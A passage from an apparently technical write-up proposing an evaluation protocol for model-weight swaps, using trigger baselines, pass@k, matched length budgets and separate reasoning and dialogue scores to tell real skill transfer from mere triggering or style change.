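averaged over problems. Problems that the base model never solves are the most informative, but some of them will have failed by bad luck. The experimenter should select them with one batch of answers and compare the models on a new batch. Even after 256 failures, the success rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. Reading some of the successful solutions would show how many were guesses.

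The second step is to give the base model the best trigger available. Wang and colleagues describe a way to find one without knowing the correct answers. They list openings that the model is already likely to write, sample 16 answers after each, and choose the opening whose answers agree most. On Olmo, this came within 1.1 points of the best of 500 openings. Worked examples and plain instructions to reason belong on the list too. Each model then gets the prompt or opening that suits it best:

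$$\mathrm{gain}=\max_c\, s(H,c)-\max_c\, s(A,c)$$

Here $s(M,c)$ is the score of model $M$ with prompt or opening $c$, $H$ is the hybrid and $A$ is the base model. The experimenter uses separate problems to choose $c$ for each model from the same list, which includes the option of no trigger. If the hybrid's gain over the base model disappears, the swap was probably only a trigger. If the gain remains, the swap may still be a better trigger than any on the list, so the test also needs pass@k.

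Third, all models need the same length budgets. The experimenter can cut the saved answers off at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 tokens and so on, and score them again at each limit. Another fair comparison gives each model the same total amount of text. In Shao and Wu's experiment, this would have allowed the base model more than two attempts for every one by the o_proj hybrid.

Finally, dialogue and reasoning need separate scores instead of Shao and Wu's single scale. The reasoning score should ignore format, and a second score should measure whether the answer follows the required format. The dialogue score should come from ordinary, non-mathematical requests, and it needs the same trigger baseline. In Olmo, different openings also changed how often the model refused harmful requests, so a change in how a model converses after a swap does not necessarily mean that a conversational skill moved.

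| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The base model with a good opening matches the hybrid | the swap triggers an existing skill |
| The hybrid beats the base model with its best trigger at small k only | the swap makes an existing skill more reliable |
| The hybrid also leads at large k, with sound solutions to problems the base model fails | the swap transfers an ability the base model could not practically use |
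| The hybrid writes more but is no more accurate at any length | the swap changes style |
| Only the score that depends on format rises | the swap changes how the model presents answers |

It would help to check the protocol on a donor with a skill that its parent almost certainly lacks. The robot-sorting model is a good candidate because its parent failed 12,800 times on the test puzzles. An experimenter could copy its output projections, attention blocks or feed-forward blocks into the parent and count the puzzles that each hybrid solves. If a hybrid solved even 10 of the 100 puzzles, a better first word in its answers would be unlikely to explain the result on its own.
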